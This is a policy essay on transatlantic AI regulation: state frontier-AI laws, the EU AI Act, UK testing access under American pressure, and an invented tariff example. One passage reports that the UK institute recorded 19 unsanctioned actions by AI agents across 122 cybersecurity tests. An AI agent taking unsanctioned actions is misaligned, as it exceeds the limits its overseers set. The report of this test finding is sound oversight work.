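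Illinois has gone further than any other state. Its SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

The Trump administration has gone beyond the Action Plan's funding pressure on states. After Trump signed the December 2025 order to curb state AI laws, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In June 2026, members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

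An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois still stood in December 2026. Colorado's law concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so a federal victory against it would not directly remove the duties on frontier developers.

### Similar safeguards by different routes?

At the G20 innovation meeting in September, American officials and executives contrasted America's light regulation with Europe's approach. Virkkunen told Axios that the difference was not so "black and white". She said American safeguards often come through court cases but address "very similar concerns".

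The table compares the main American controls with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

| Control | Who must act | What they disclose, and to whom | Binding? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers of covered models that choose to take part | The model, to federal agencies | No | The order is; the threshold and framework are not |
| CAISI agreements | Developers that sign | The model, to CAISI | No | Few results |
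| June 2026 directive | Anthropic | Nothing; it had to deny access to foreigners | Yes | Only after a leak |
| State laws | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks, to the public; serious incidents, to state authorities | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties for the most capable | A summary of training content, to the public; technical documents and serious incidents, to the AI Office | Yes | The duties are; most documents are not |

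Virkkunen's claim is most accurate for the state laws. A developer that writes a safety framework for California can reuse much of it in Europe, where the code of practice also calls for one. Both systems also require incident reports. The penalties are much smaller in New York, where a first violation carries a $1 million penalty, than under the AI Act, where some companies could owe hundreds of millions of euros.

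The federal controls are much less like the EU's. According to RUSI, the main difference is the basis for government access. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models under powers set out publicly in the AI Act, while the American order relies on a threshold that outsiders cannot see. A company in Europe can find out in advance what it must do and can challenge a fine in court. Nobody outside the American process can tell whether officials applied the same standard to OpenAI and xAI, or what they would do if a model failed.

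Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could exploit the details and a developer that knew the threshold might train a model to score just below it. But these reasons do not explain why the White House withheld the unclassified framework, which includes rules on confidentiality and the choice of partners.

The American approach also has one practical advantage. Federal officials can examine a model weeks before release, whereas the AI Act does not require developers to wait for the Commission's approval. The EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos two months after Anthropic first gave an earlier version to selected American organisations. RUSI adds that laboratories hesitate to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator.

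Published duties can also leave a lot to the companies' discretion. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers still largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and don't have to disclose that these are choices. The AI Office could receive a complete set of documents and still not know why a company stopped testing when it did. Martino Lena wants a public classification of such choices, which would reveal them without prescribing what companies should choose.

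Voluntary review is a poor substitute for the AI Act's duties because a developer can withdraw and a new administration can end it. It could complement them well, since it gives officials early access that the Act doesn't guarantee. Kerry wants Congress to legislate the review of advanced models and require transparency and risk assessment. Anthropic also wants a statutory process that would let the government block unsafe releases. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing their duties, it would remove the American rules that most resemble Europe's.

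## Does the fight over regulation weaken safety cooperation?

On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. He told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). He also doubted how much one country's law could achieve while the United States and China develop most frontier AI (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

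Less than three weeks earlier, by contrast, a committee of British MPs had listed a "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British policy (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

Reynolds and the MPs both recognize that British testers need foreign companies' consent for access, but they disagree about whether a law would secure that access or endanger it. Analysts also disagree about the American campaign against regulation. Some think it damages safety cooperation, while others think technical work is largely protected from it. Some argue that lighter rules would make cooperation easier, and others argue that international rivalry explains both the campaign and the weak cooperation.

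### How pressure could do damage

American pressure may stop governments from passing laws that would help their testers. The London law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls this the "Washington effect" and describes a "palpable chilling effect" on other governments' willingness to intervene. The British AI bill is the best example. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports that the bill would have made companies give their models to the British institute for testing, and that fear of an American backlash repeatedly delayed it. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that media reports attributed the delay partly to a wish to avoid tariffs.

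Without such a law, the institute has no right to see any model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that its early access to models has been under threat. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, wants a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for a model's release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

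The US government's actions in 2026 showed that goodwill can be fragile. It asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models before release, then reversed the request by 11 October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) reports this, citing the Telegraph newspaper. The request may explain why Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without British tests.

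A legal duty might not have solved this problem. Britain could fine a developer for selling an untested model there, but it could not make Washington let the developer hand the model over. The company would have to defy one government or leave the British market, and Reynolds fears that it would leave. The argument is right that voluntary access is weak, but it overstates how much a medium-sized country could gain by making access compulsory.

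Pressure may also make governments reluctant to act on what testers find. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) suggests that leaders who want to calm other disputes with Trump may hesitate to push AI policies he dislikes. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because if a minister did nothing about an alarming test result, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

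Lost trust is the vaguest part of the argument. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that tariffs could strain alliances and undermine the G7 and the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for the EU and the United States. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026) reports that a second parliamentary committee warned in July 2026 that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access to advanced AI. That warning came weeks after the American directive on Anthropic's models, so export controls had done at least some of the damage to trust, separately from the dispute over regulation.

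Some cooperation doesn't require trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable safety pact between the two rivals would rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The same point helps explain Britain's position, since an arrangement that rests only on goodwill is the most vulnerable when relations worsen.

If Britain passed its testing law and American developers kept sending models early, the argument that US pressure seriously damages safety cooperation would be much weaker. The EU is already a partial counterexample, because it kept its rules for general-purpose models, stayed in the Network and eventually got access to Anthropic's most powerful model. But companies would find it much harder to give up the EU market than the British one, so smaller countries cannot assume the same treatment.

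### An illustration with tariffs and testing

A threat could stop mandatory testing while leaving technical cooperation alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country gets a net gain of 2 from making developers submit their models for testing. Washington then threatens to respond with a tariff that would cost the country 15, and the government sees a 20 per cent chance that Washington will impose it. The expected loss is 3, which is more than the gain of 2, so the government drops the requirement.

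Sharing test methods with other countries brings a smaller gain, 2 in this example, at a cost of 1. It draws no tariff, so the government continues to share them.

| Policy | Gain | Cost | Expected loss from tariff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing, no threat | 5 | 3 | 0 | +2 |
| Mandatory testing under threat | 5 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Sharing test methods | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The threat works even though the tariff will probably never come. Any chance of a tariff above about 13 per cent is enough to deter the government from passing the testing law, because 13 per cent of the 15 the country would lose from the tariff is roughly the 2 it would gain from the law. An observer would see no tariff and no testing law, and might conclude that the government had never wanted the law.

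The example leaves out harm that crosses borders. According to CEPA, when the British institute tested GPT-5 before its release, it found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. Those tests benefited people everywhere. If mandatory testing in the example is worth 4 to other countries, all the countries together gain 3 from it, even after the expected tariff loss. The country still stops requiring tests because it counts only its own loss of 1.

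Coalitions could change the result. Britain's technology secretary said in April 2026 that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Researchers at the University of Oxford also recommend working with such countries. Suppose three countries require testing together and split the cost of one tariff equally. Each expects to lose only 1 from the tariff and comes out 1 ahead. But if Washington imposes a tariff costing 15 on each of them, sharing the cost saves them nothing, and the coalition helps only if it makes retaliation less likely. A coalition would also give developers a larger market to lose, which partly answers Reynolds's objection to acting alone.

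Voters also affect whether the government keeps the tests. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) reported that public demand for stronger AI safeguards was growing worldwide, though it also argued that the EU overregulated. If the government would lose 2 in support by dropping the tests, it does better to keep them and accept the expected loss of 1.

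The least realistic assumption is that the US government leaves technical cooperation alone. Its 2026 request to developers affected voluntary testing, and did not involve a tariff or a British testing law. A country can still share methods under such a restriction, but those methods are less useful if its testers have no new models to use them on.

### Technical work kept apart from the law

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, is more optimistic. He told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust", which CEPA attributes to Britain's membership in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries. He could even imagine the institute sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon.

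The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* also identifies openings for Europe. It notes that the Trump administration stayed in the Network and kept some Biden-era rules on how federal agencies manage high-risk AI. It recommends that Europeans present their proposals in terms of catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy instead of "AI safety", a term that has become politically contentious in Washington. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) also found that governments were beginning to converge on cyber risks.

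Brookings made a more general case in February 2025, comparing AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another route when one connection fails. If a summit collapses, officials can still meet in a standards body or test a model together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that joint safety research between rivals might succeed even if other initiatives fail.

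Joint work by researchers in the United States and China offers some support for this. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* finds that their collaboration on AI governance intensified while the two governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement. In March 2026, for example, the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI. But scholars can meet without controlling any models, while a government institute that wants to test an unreleased model needs much more cooperation from the other side.

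The usual historical comparison is with nuclear technology. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries while they signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines, so commercial rivalry did not rule out cooperation on safety. But unlike the Network's guidance, the arms control agreements limited what each government could do. The nuclear powers also had an international agency and ways to check compliance. Kraus notes that AI has no equivalent institution and that reliable technology for verifying AI commitments does not yet exist.

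More recently, Washington reportedly suspended its technology deal with Britain in December 2025, partly over food standards. Seven months later, the two countries' AI institutes still published a joint assessment of a Chinese model. Their working relationship therefore survived a trade dispute, at least when the model came from a common rival.

The US government's request that developers withhold new models from Britain is the strongest evidence against this optimism. Britain had kept testing apart from regulation, as the argument recommends, and the US government interfered anyway. It later changed its mind, which suggests that the relationship can recover, but the British institute couldn't have known at the time that it would. A second such request would make it hard to call the partnership robust.

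The United States has stayed in the Network even though another member, the EU's AI Office, is a regulator. This is another reason to doubt that separation from regulation protects technical work. Perhaps the Network survives because its work is useful and its members have to do little.

Narrow aims also have drawbacks. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* warns that the shift from "AI safety" to "AI security" could reduce attention to fairness and bias, and cause friction with governments that care about them. Velliet recommends working with Washington on cybersecurity, child protection and online fraud, but doubts that American diplomats will pursue such limited topics, because their leaders have little interest in making Europe a priority. The Ada Lovelace Institute complains that British testing has no connection to regulatory action, though this separation reassures Washington.

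### The case for lighter common rules

Nagrath thinks Europe should, in its own interest, simplify its rules and work more closely with Washington on AI policy. Supporters of this approach see a safety benefit as well as an economic one. They argue that if the leading developers stay in allied countries and face similar requirements, governments can examine their models more easily and the companies can spend less time satisfying conflicting demands.

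Developers risk facing conflicting demands. CEPA lists a G7 safety project, the AI Act, two separate American evaluation processes and a UN panel, and warns of a "patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes". A developer's best security specialists might have to repeat much the same test for several governments instead of fixing the problems found in the first. Tanner and colleagues report a similar concern about governments' differing rules for reporting incidents.

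Their example of a solution, however, comes from regulators. New York and California, which have both passed binding laws for frontier developers, have coordinated their definitions of AI incidents. This made their rules more alike without making them lighter. The argument for common rules is therefore much stronger than the argument for light ones, though its supporters often present the two together.

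A separate argument for waiting is that governments can write better laws later. Kraus, who worries about the retreat from safety, accepts that early rules may suit the technology badly. For example, a law might require one round of tests when a model's training ends, but the results could soon be out of date if future systems keep learning while people use them.

But waiting has become riskier as AI agents have grown more capable. In late July 2026 the British institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the agents, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The institute found no resulting harm. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, afterwards defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law.

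Britain's record partly supports the idea that light rules help safety by giving countries better access to models. It has no general AI law, and its institute has tested more than 30 frontier models. But Bradley credits early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff, which a country with stricter rules could also provide. Britain also received the American request despite its light regulation.

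A voluntary approach does not always reassure Washington either. Before the 2025 Paris summit, the EU and Britain's AI Safety Institute had opened offices in California to deal directly with American companies. Lawfare reports that this concerned some American lawmakers, even though the British institute had no regulatory power.

### Rivalry as a common cause

The quarrel over regulation and the weakness of safety cooperation may have the same cause. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments that see AI as an arms race fear falling behind, so they cut rules at home and avoid firm commitments abroad. It notes that the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration was to meet again, and argues that the G7's reports on advanced models were voluntary for the same reason. Both agreements predate Trump's second term.

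Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung applies similar reasoning to the United States and the EU, which it sees as competing for AI innovation when they could be working together on AI's risks. On this view, the EU would have softened some rules even without complaints from American officials.

France's change of position is the best evidence for this. According to Kraus, France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former French digital minister, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. The Biden administration was in office at the time and was promoting AI safety.

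Washington also treated its allies as secondary before 2025. Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, describe coordination with Europe as limited even under Biden. His administration pressed the Netherlands to restrict exports of chip-making machines to China, and planned limits on chip exports that treated Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states less favourably than other EU members. Trump withdrew that plan, to the relief of European governments, but Calcara and Meyers think his administration has gone further than Biden's in seeing allies mainly as export markets.

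Rivalry with China explains the timing less well. It was already intense in 2024, when the United States helped found the Network and signed the Seoul declaration. Something else must have changed by February 2025, when the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. The success of DeepSeek's R1 model that January may have heightened the sense of a race, but a president who distrusted multilateral agreements had also taken office. Kraus considers the Trump administration's influence the main cause of the wider retreat from safety, and competition and industry lobbying lesser causes.

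Talks between Washington and Beijing also fit poorly with the idea that fear of China is the main obstacle to safety cooperation. If it were, the United States should find it hardest to cooperate with China. Instead, it agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with Beijing while refusing to join many of its allies in calling for mandatory tests. The talks have produced little so far, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* advised low expectations for them. But their existence suggests that Washington's dislike of international rules is an obstacle separate from its rivalry with China.

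Rivals can also have good reasons to cooperate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) compares the value of racing to build very powerful AI with the value of holding back. Including the benefits of deterrence and cooperation raises the value of holding back from 3 to 5, and the paper concludes that the overall incentives favour cooperation. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the tariff example, but the paper shows that a race does not by itself make cooperation irrational and that governments may be misjudging their own interests.

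American pressure could still have done damage even if the fight over regulation and weaker safety cooperation share a cause. Rivalry may have led Washington to protect its developers from foreign rules, and that protection may then have led Britain to delay its bill. If the United States dropped its threats and Britain then passed a testing law, American pressure had probably caused the delay. If ministers still refused because they wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, the commercial race would be the better explanation.
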